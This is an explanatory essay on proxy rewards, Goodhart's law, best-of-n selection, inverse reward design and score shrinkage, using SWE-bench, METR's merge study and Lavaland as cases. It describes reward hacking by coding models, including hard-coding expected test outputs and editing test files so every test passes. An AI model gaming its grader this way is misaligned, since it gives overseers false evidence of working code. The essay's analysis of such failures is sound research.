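# Proxy Rewards and Grader Scores as Noisy Evidence of Intended Goals

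## Proxy rewards, graders and optimisation pressure

A proxy reward is a number that developers use to train or select an AI system when they cannot measure what they care about directly or often enough. Developers now use such numbers at every stage of a language model's development. People compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices, a test suite runs the code, another model marks the essay, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns a high mark. These marks are useful but imperfect. A statistician would treat an imperfect measurement as noisy evidence and use it to infer the underlying quantity. Researchers have used a fair amount of mathematics and many experiments to study how far this approach works for rewards and scores, and where it fails.

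### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a company trains a model to repair bugs in open-source software. The model reads a bug report and the surrounding code and writes a patch. A program applies the patch, runs the project's tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks built from real bug reports, grades patches this way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests for each task. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass after the repair. Tests in the second group already pass and must still pass afterwards, so a repair that breaks something else gets no credit.

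The company does not want a clean test run for its own sake. It wants a patch that fixes the bug and that the project's maintainers would accept. How good a patch is by that standard is its *intended value*, V. The number that the test run returns is the *score*, U, and the difference X = U − V is the *error*. On the crudest scale V is 1 for a patch that the maintainers would merge and 0 for any other, so X is +1 for a bad patch that passes, −1 for a good patch that fails, and 0 when test run and maintainers agree. (Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the other way round, so their "proxy gap" has the opposite sign.)

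The *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions. In this case it is the model, which gives a probability to every patch it could write for a given bug report. The test suite is a *grader*, meaning any automated process that scores outputs. When the model is trained on the grader's score, that score is the proxy reward. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way that defeats the intention behind it, for instance with a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them.

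No test suite can grade a conversation, so developers use a language model as a judge, or train a *reward model* to predict how well people would rate an output. Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains. The method assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where r is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and fits r to the choices. This probability depends only on differences in r, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Writing U = V + X assumes that someone has put U and V on a common scale.

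METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, studied whether AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would be good enough to merge. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some did not fix the reported bug, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The estimate of one half allows for noise in the maintainers' judgments, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had in fact merged. The tests seemed to reject good patches less often than they passed bad ones. When maintainers reviewed a small sample of failing patches, covering 27 issues, they found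 a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

That last result does not hold for every test suite. In 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working code, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. X can therefore be positive or negative, and much of it is specific to the task, because every patch run against the same bad test is subject to the same error.

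Developers use U in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many patches, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make patches like the high-scoring ones more probable. The process then repeats with the adjusted policy. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n patches for the same bug and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. With either method, the outputs that reach the user have a different distribution from those of the *reference policy*, which is the policy before optimisation.

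### What a score is evidence of

One can treat the score as the definition of the goal. This is right for a chess program, because the rules determine what counts as winning and there is no separate question of whether a win was what anyone intended. If the score defines the goal, X is zero by definition and reward hacking is impossible, so the patch that recognises its test inputs counts as a good patch.

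One can instead take the score as evidence about a goal that lies outside it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this view to reward functions, treating a designed reward as an observation about the intended reward, "rather than the definition". Interpreting a score this way requires an account of how it was produced, because the same U can be strong evidence or nearly worthless. For example, a pass is stronger evidence from a model that has never seen the tests than from one that has trained against them for months.

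Evidence of what, though? There are at least three unknowns that a score might bear on, and it is easy to slide between them.

- What did the designer want? Here the unknown is the whole standard V, over every possible output, and the evidence is the designer's choice of this reward over others. Somebody who writes tests for leap years presumably wants correct dates in general, including in years that no test covers.
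- How good is this output? Now the standard is fixed and the unknown is its value for one patch. The evidence is the patch's own score, together with some knowledge of how often such scores mislead. METR's "roughly half" is an answer to this question.
- What is a trained model pursuing? The unknown is a fact about the model, and the evidence is that training selected it for high scores. As long as the tests are good, a model that tries to write working code and a model that tries to get a pass will have almost the same record, so the record does little to tell them apart.

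A company could know exactly what it wanted and confirm by careful review that a patch is excellent, yet still not know whether the model that wrote it was trying to produce working code or to get a high score from the grader.

### Optimisation pressure and the calibrated range

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly developers select outputs, or train a policy, for a high score. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the optimised policy π from the reference policy:

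$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy, we draw outputs y from the optimised policy, work out how many times more likely each is than under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If a developer keeps only the outputs in a class to which the reference policy gives probability p, the KL divergence is log(1/p), so keeping only a one-in-twenty class gives a divergence of about 3 nats. Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually maximises the expected score minus a multiple of this divergence, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

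For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's outputs by score and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is uniform on that scale. The best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over that density gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | KL by the formula | Same KL as keeping only a class of |
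|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 1 in 37 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 nats | 1 in 3,700 |

The growth is slow. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 costs a hundred times as much computation and adds 4.6 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers have quoted it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) later reached the same bound by a more general route. The first paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, scored 0 and 1. At most, best-of-n can return the output scored 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails there because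 it assumes that outputs never tie. With long texts and finely graded scores, where each output is very improbable, the formula is close as long as n is not too large. For the coding model with its pass-or-fail score, it can be far too high. If one patch in ten passes, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, about 2.3 nats, however many patches are sampled.

A deeper weakness of KL divergence as a measure of pressure is that it counts every kind of change alike. If the reference policy opens one patch in a thousand with a haiku, a policy that always does so but is otherwise the same has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from it, yet is no better or worse at fixing bugs. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence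 than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. KL works well for comparisons within one method.

Distance from the reference policy matters because people have normally compared U with V on that policy's outputs. The *calibrated range* consists of the kinds of output that have been compared this way. For METR's one-half figure, the range covers 95 issues from three Python projects, mostly small repairs (the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average), and five models, the latest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure might hold for a thousand-line change, or for a model trained hard against these tests, but METR did not measure either case.

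Selection can also return an output whose score is outside the calibrated range, even though the reference policy could have written it. Best-of-10,000 typically returns an output from about the top ten-thousandth of the reference policy's outputs by score. A check on 300 random outputs has roughly a 3% chance of including any from that group. The check may therefore find that score tracks value well across the 300 outputs without showing whether it does so for the one the developer keeps.

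### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and is vaguer. Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

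In the *regressional* case, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. This can be modelled as U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is the error, which is normally distributed whatever V is. Suppose a coding model's patches are scored by the share of tests they pass, and some tests pass or fail at random because of network delays. The highest-scoring patch out of a hundred is probably both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality. With this kind of noise, choosing a patch with a higher score still gets a better patch on average, but the improvement is smaller than the difference in scores. The remedy in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is to "just use Bayes", since anyone who knows how widely V and X vary can work out how much to lower the score.

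*Extremal* failure happens when selection moves into a region where the old relation between U and V no longer holds. The relation may always have been more complicated than a narrow range of data could reveal, or it may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in gales beyond its design limit. A reward model for code might learn from short patches in which extra error handling went with quality. Optimising against it would then produce patches that wrap every line in error handling and score higher than anything in the training data, but that no maintainer would accept. Gao and colleagues explain answer length in the same way, and mention having seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

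The *causal* mechanism requires an intervention on a feature that the proxy rewards. Suppose the reward model scores patches higher when they have long descriptions, because careful programmers tend to write both full descriptions and good code. If the team adds a script that pads every description, scores rise but the code stays the same, because longer descriptions don't cause better code; the programmers' care causes both.

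In the *adversarial* case, another agent with its own goals causes the damage. For example, a coding model whose only goal is to pass edits the test file so that every test succeeds. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects here, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In these cases, a regulator sets up an incentive and agents respond to it. Training on test results looks much like this. In 2022 Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because the models were not capable enough. Wang and colleagues now list test rewriting among the typical forms of reward hacking in coding agents. Whether a given edit to a test file is adversarial still depends on what the model was pursuing. Training might also have made such edits frequent without the model representing the grader at all, and the edited file would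 look the same.

Strictly, "noise" describes only the regressional mechanism. In the extremal case, the error depends on which region the output comes from, and selection favours outputs from the region where the error occurs. With the padding script, the designers themselves break the link between score and value, and the model that edits its tests produces the error on purpose. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues for dropping the regressional case from Goodhart's law, because the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong and an imperfect correlation always leaves some irreducible error. If that is right, the noise reading covers only the part of the taxonomy that was never the main concern.

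A rough way to tell random error from systematic error is to ask whether repeating the measurement would help. Rerunning a flaky test suite twenty times averages out the luck. But if the suite has no test for leap years, a patch that gets leap years wrong will pass every time. The maintainers' complaints about style in METR's review reflect systematic error, because the SWE-bench tests do not measure style and no number of reruns would have exposed the problem.

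## Reading a designed reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

Someone who writes a test suite with no test for leap years may not mind how a patch handles them, or she may never have thought about them. We can't tell which from the suite alone, but it helps to know what she tried it on. If she had watched a model's patches fail on 29 February and left the suite unchanged, we would conclude that she didn't mind, but we couldn't conclude anything if no dates ever came up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, called inverse reward design, for robots whose designers write the reward by hand.

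### From a reward back to an intention

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so the value her reward gives lava is arbitrary.

The environment M is the map and the rules of movement, without any reward. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of positions and moves in one run through M. The list of features φ(ξ) contains the quantities a reward may depend on, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. Rewards are weighted sums of these features. Alice's written reward is $U(\xi) = \tilde{w}^\top \phi(\xi)$, and the intended value is $V(\xi) = w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)$. She has never written down the weights w*, though she can tell good driving from bad.

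Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, following earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, call Alice's problem a *reward design problem*. It consists of the intended reward, the environment she has in mind, the set of rewards she could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each of them. She has to write the reward that leads the robot to behave best in that environment, as judged by the intended reward. Singh's group had asked why a designer who knows exactly what she wants might still give a limited agent a different reward, for instance because the agent learns faster from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited and makes mistakes.

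The inverse problem starts from the reward she wrote, the environment and the model of the robot, and asks for the intended reward. Something has to connect the two, and the connecting assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. As a formula,

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, M)\right]\right).$$

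To evaluate this, we let the robot optimise the reward $\tilde{w}$ on the training map, take the average intended value of the resulting trajectories, multiply it by β and exponentiate. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and when β is large she almost always writes the best one available. The written weights affect the result only through the behaviour they produce on M, so two rewards that send the robot along the same paths there are equally likely, even if their weights differ.

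Write $\tilde{\phi}$ for the average features of the trajectories that Alice's reward produces. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w for the intended weights once her reward is known:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\,dv.$$

Here v ranges over all the rewards Alice could have written, and $\phi_v$ holds the average features of the behaviour that v produces. The normaliser Z(w) measures how well those rewards would have done collectively if w were what she wanted. Without it, anything Alice wrote would appear to strongly support a candidate w that assigns high reward to every trajectory.

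Z(w) also takes the most computation, because each v in the integral requires solving a planning problem and the integral must be recomputed for every candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a finite number of rewards, plans for each, and adds up the results. The second replaces the integral over rewards with an integral over trajectories, $\left(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^\beta$, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The robot plans on the training map with Alice's reward, records the average features of its own behaviour, and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is better at designing rewards, so it counts more demonstrations.

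### Is lava harmless?

A small example shows what we can and cannot infer from the formula. Let β = 1, and let each step have weight −1. Each lava crossing has weight either 0 (harmless) or −10, and saves 3 steps. Alice can write one of two rewards, one that makes the robot cross lava when that is shorter and one that makes it go around. Assume the robot always takes the best path under the reward it is given.

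Suppose the training map has no lava. Both rewards then produce the same path, so Alice is equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of lava. The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing the reward shouldn't change the robot's prior. If the robot put the probability that lava is harmful at 30% before it saw the reward, it should still do so afterwards, even if Alice's file contains the line "lava: 0".

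Now put lava on the training map, in the way of the shortest path.

| | Lava harmless | Lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of crossing, relative to going round | +3 | −7 |
| Probability that Alice writes the crossing reward | $e^{3}/(e^{3}+1)$ = 0.953 | $e^{-7}/(e^{-7}+1)$ = 0.00091 |
| Probability that she writes the avoiding reward | 0.047 | 0.999 |

If Alice wrote the crossing reward, the evidence favours "harmless" by 0.953 to 0.00091, or about 1,000 to 1. If she wrote the avoiding reward, it favours "harmful" by only about 21 to 1. The ratios differ because, in the model, designers make mistakes with small losses much more often than mistakes with large ones. Avoiding harmless lava wastes 3 steps, while crossing harmful lava loses 7.

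With the same numbers, dropping the normaliser Z makes the answer depend on which route we count as zero, which is an arbitrary choice. If going round is zero, the crossing reward favours "harmless" by $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. If crossing is zero, the ratio is exactly 1. With Z in place, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1 either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that adding a constant to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, both for the exact formula and for the version with pretended demonstrations.

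No such theorem covers the choice of β. At β = 0.1 the crossing reward favours "harmless" by only 1.7 to 1. Doubling every penalty has the same effect as doubling β, so β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward and can't be determined from the reward itself. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) warn in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that β may need tuning for each application, because too low a value wastes evidence and too high a value can overfit.

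### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that maximised the written reward literally with robots that sampled rewards from the posterior, using either approximation, and planned for the worst case among them. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it entered a lava cell.

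In two versions of the task, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain. One version had an indicator for lava, but no training map contained lava, so any weight on that indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training. The other version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors with three indicators each, and the sensors always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A literal robot whose reward relied on the first sensor would drive to the lava if the lava was closer than the real target. Under the inference, rewards that relied on the other sensor were equally plausible, so the cautious robot headed for a cell that both sensors registered as the target.

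The other two versions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on the terrain. The two versions differed in how the experimenters built the reward. Under "raw observations", they took 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target and fitted a linear function of the 50 numbers to the values +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Under "classifier features", they trained a classifier to identify the terrain and attached the same three values to its output.

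With indicators, the robots that used the posterior reliably avoided lava, and the pattern was much the same with raw observations. Every method did considerably worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to give every lava cell a label, and on a map with many lava cells there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target. Inference was harder for a different reason. The behaviour it used as evidence was planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled, and labelling is a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. Inference therefore had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. With raw observations, the first task was easy because the written reward was already linear.

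In the versions with indicators, the experimenters picked the written reward uniformly at random, so those runs don't test whether the likelihood describes how people choose rewards. They do test whether the inference leaves the value of lava uncertain, and whether caution then keeps the robot off it. A robot that avoided all unfamiliar terrain would have scored just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one in training.

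### What a speaker would have said

They compare their method to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, although the sentence doesn't strictly imply it. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. The listener compares what the speaker said with what else she could have said.

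Hadfield-Menell's lecture slides *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrate the calculation with faces that may wear glasses or a hat. Of three people, one wears neither, one wears only glasses, and one wears both. A speaker says "My friend has glasses." A literal listener gives each of the two people with glasses a probability of one half. A speaker whose friend wears both, and who expects a literal listener, would do better to say "hat", which picks out one person. If she chooses each word in proportion to the probability that such a listener picks the right person, she says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three. A speaker whose friend wears only glasses has to say "glasses". A listener who reasons about the speaker this way puts the odds at 3 to 1 that the friend has no hat.

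In inverse reward design, the robot that maximises the written reward is the literal listener. Alice is the speaker, who picks a reward for its effect on that robot. The robot that computes a posterior is the listener who reasons about her choice.

Leaving something out of a reward is evidence of what the designer wanted only if including it could have changed the robot's behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If Alice's map had no lava, a lava penalty would have changed nothing, so she had no reason to write one, and the formula gives the omission no weight. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the analogy that she doesn't mind lava because she didn't mention it, just as it would be a mistake to draw conclusions from a speaker not mentioning the hat if he had never seen it. If the map did have lava, the missing penalty would be strong evidence that she doesn't mind it.

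### Choosing the question and choosing the map

If a reward is evidence only about the environment its designer had in mind, she can write a separate reward for each environment. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every environment, but fixing one case often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write separate rewards for several environments and multiplied the likelihoods to get one posterior. This assumes that the written rewards are independent of each other given the intended reward. Across two user studies, one in grid worlds with 30 online participants and one with a simulated robot arm in a home, separate design took 51% less time on average than tuning a single reward. The robot that planned with the combined posterior also had 70% less regret on new environments, where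 regret is how far it fell short of the best achievable intended value. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid worlds, the experimenters showed participants the desired behaviour and asked for a reward that produced it, so participants did not have to work out what good behaviour was.

Active inverse reward design instead limits which rewards the designer can choose from. Mindermann and colleagues imagine Alice tuning a flight-booking assistant until it picks the \$7 nonstop flight she wants. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she never penalised them because the assistant never picked one from her training list. The plain method learns that the \$7 flight is the best on the list, but not how she would rank the rest. The active method therefore asks her to choose between two rewards, one that leads the assistant to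 book a \$6 overnight flight and one that leads it to book an \$8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which reveals her dislike of overnight flights.

When Alice chooses freely among N rewards there are at most N possible answers. Comparing them two at a time can reveal her whole ranking, and there are N! of those. To decide what to ask next, the method computes the expected information gain of each possible query,

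$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{w^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid w^*]\big],$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the system can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be close to tossing a coin. Mindermann and colleagues also tried a form of query closer to ordinary practice, in which she sets one or a few weights while the system holds the others fixed.

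They ran the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a navigation task with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small queries did better than the plain method on new environments, and actively chosen ones did better still. But the designer was simulated, and her answers came from the same likelihood and β that the inference assumed. Real designers who err in other ways might give less useful answers.

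No query of this kind would have helped with lava. The overnight flights were always on Alice's list, though never chosen. But on a map without lava, every attitude to lava produces the same behaviour, so no menu of rewards can separate them. Mindermann and colleagues state this limit. The remedy is to change the map, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does this by having the system propose environments. After each reward, the system looks for the environment in which a new reward from the designer would be most informative, shows it to her and asks her to revise. In the small case above, the odds start at 1 to 1, and showing Alice one map with lava moves them to either 1,000 to 1 or 21 to 1.

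Informative environments turn out to be ones where the current reward fails, although He and Dragan didn't search for failures. A new reward for a road teaches more when plausible intentions imply different ways of driving there, and on those roads the current best guess is often wrong. In a simulated task where a car had to merge into another lane, the method proposed a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles, and the car crashed there. Picking the most crowded scenes worked less well because earlier rewards often already handled crowding. Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution designed rewards over four rounds, and the proposed environments led to fewer collisions, stops and departures from the road than random or crowded ones did. The method can only propose environments its simulator can generate, so it will never propose one with lava if the simulator has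 none.

### Whether real designers fit the likelihood

The likelihood assumes that people choose rewards for the behaviour those rewards produce, which is roughly what people do. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their reward. In all eight cases, they had adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained policy. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

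Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people, most of them graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour each to design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards had an optimal policy that did the task properly, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since a reward that is right in some layouts and wrong in others is better treated as evidence of what the designer wanted than as a specification of it.

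The same study also has findings that conflict with the method's error model, which assumes that designers pick better rewards more often than worse ones and that their mistakes have no other pattern. It found that 83% of the experts made the same mistake in reasoning. They ranked the four situations by how good each one seemed and chose numbers to match, without considering that the agent would add the rewards up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but with these rewards the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the likelihood uses an agent model that plans perfectly, this reward counts as evidence that the participant wanted an agent that never eats. An inference method that accounted for the mistake could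 recover the ranking and do much better, and Booth and colleagues suggest building one.

The agent model is another source of error. The formula needs the behaviour that the designer expected or saw, and the participants saw whatever their chosen algorithm had learned in the time available. One of their rewards, trained with a common algorithm called DDQN, kept the agent fed for about 232,000 time steps over the whole of training. The same reward trained with another algorithm, A2C, kept it fed for 107. If a designer selected that reward after watching DDQN, an inference that assumed A2C would be badly wrong about what the designer wanted. A reward's value as evidence therefore depends on the learning algorithm behind the behaviour as well as on the environment. These results come from one toy task, but it was easy, and designers with harder problems are unlikely to be more careful.

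Designers can also select only on what they notice, so strictly the exponent in the likelihood should contain the value of the behaviour as Alice judged it. Language models now write many robot rewards through a process much like hers. A model proposes several rewards, and the system trains a policy under each and keeps the reward that produced the best policy. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding the reward whose trained policy gets the highest score for matching an instruction. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round on a button-pressing task, where a language model wrote eight rewards and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Because this process explicitly selects rewards by behaviour, the form of the likelihood fits it better than it fits human designers. But the selection uses a benchmark score or a vision model's rating,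 so the chosen reward is evidence about that score or rating, which is itself a proxy for V.

How far a designed reward can be from its designer's intention depends on the task. For the same benchmark, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each robot had done the job. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.26 on tasks with a humanoid robot. Nine of the 67 policies learned on the humanoid tasks earned more than three quarters of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In an assistive task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons. Force is hard to see on video, so a designer who chose rewards by watching videos could have kept that one in good faith.

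### The range of hypotheses, and the right map

Bayesian inference can only find an intention that was among the hypotheses it started with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of these values would come close to what Alice wants, and the posterior would settle on something wrong. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a version of this failure by giving the designer an intended reward with interactions between features and letting the inference consider only plain weighted sums. The posterior became narrow, as if the system had learned what the designer wanted, while regret in new environments stayed high. This false certainty is a problem for a method that relies on uncertainty for safety, and more evidence may not correct it. In a related setting where a robot learns from a person's orders, *The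 Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that if the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot goes on taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

The system must also know which environments the designer actually considered. If the robot wrongly believes that the training map had no lava, it ignores good evidence and keeps its prior. The opposite mistake is worse, because the robot then takes Alice's silence about lava for a deliberate choice and raises the odds that lava is safe by a factor of 1,000. Accounting for uncertainty about the map greatly reduces this effect. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that Alice tested on a map with lava. With the numbers used earlier, a reward that permits crossing lava then favours "harmless" by only about 18 to 1, because there is a 10% chance that Alice's map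 had no lava to prompt her to penalise it. At 50%, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

### Rewards that nobody chose for their behaviour

Most rewards for language models come from reward models, which are fitted to predict people's choices between answers rather than written by hand. The fitting does not take into account what a policy would do if it were trained on the reward model, so the likelihood in inverse reward design does not describe how these rewards are made.

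The natural likelihood for a fitted reward model is that of its labels. If people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(V(a) − V(b)), the likelihood of V is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons. The reward model is a function of those comparisons, so anyone who already has them learns nothing more about V from the fitted weights. Labels have one advantage over a designed reward, which Mindermann and colleagues sought with small queries: they rank mediocre answers as well as identifying the best. But a designed reward can be more informative about optimised behaviour, because a designer who has watched a robot optimise her reward has seen that behaviour and accepted it, while labellers have seen only the answers they were shown.

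In Lavaland, the difference happened not to matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted the raw-observation reward, a small learned model, by regression to labelled terrain, and successfully applied the same likelihood to it. Neither the labels nor the training map contained lava, so both ways of reading the reward left the value of lava uncertain.

The two readings, through the labels and through the likelihood of inverse reward design, differ when optimisation on familiar inputs produces unfamiliar outputs. Gao and colleagues, for example, saw optimised policies give overlong answers to ordinary prompts, and nobody had labelled answers like these. If we treat the reward model as a summary of its labels, it is only weak evidence about whether the developers wanted such answers. The likelihood of inverse reward design makes it strong evidence, because the developers "chose" this reward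 and it produces long answers in the training environment. The inference would therefore take the results of over-optimisation as evidence that the developers wanted long answers.

Some developers choose among reward models by the behaviour of the policies trained on them. They may train a policy on each candidate, read what the policies write, and keep the reward model whose policy they like best. That last step is reward design in Alice's sense, and her likelihood applies to it. However, a choice among eight candidates can convey at most three bits about what the developers want.

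## Reading a score as true value plus noise

Inverse reward design is about what the designer wanted. Once that is settled, we can ask how good a high-scoring patch is likely to be. In the most favourable case, the error in the score is pure noise. Let V be a patch's value on a continuous scale where the reference policy's patches average zero, and let its score be U = V + X as before, where X is the error. Assume that V and X are independent and normally distributed, and that X also averages zero.

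### The discount

We want the average value of the patches that scored u. First we find the number b for which V − bU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of the two is var(V) − b(var(V) + var(X)), which is zero when b = var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so V − bU averages zero at every score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(X)}\,u.$$

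If the patches average some other value μ, the same factor applies to the distance between the score and μ. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean.

The factor is one half when the variances are equal. Eric Neyman's blog post *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) illustrates this with a government office that runs trials of two thousand health interventions. The interventions' quality and the trials' noise each have a standard deviation of 1. Each trial is unbiased, meaning that many repetitions would average out to the true quality. Even so, an intervention with a result of 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because quality and noise contribute equally to a typical result. Showing that a grader is unbiased therefore doesn't justify taking its scores at face value.

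The discount depends on how the error arises. In a comment under *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman describes a study that measures short-term effects perfectly and long-term effects not at all. The equivalent for code would be a test suite that measures correctness exactly when V also includes readability, which is unrelated to correctness. A patch's expected value is then its score, with no discount. The error is the readability with its sign reversed, so it depends on V and the independence assumption fails.

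### Keeping the best of n

If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, of which on average half is value and half is error.

| n | Average top score | Its true value | Its error | True value if the grader were perfect |
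|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

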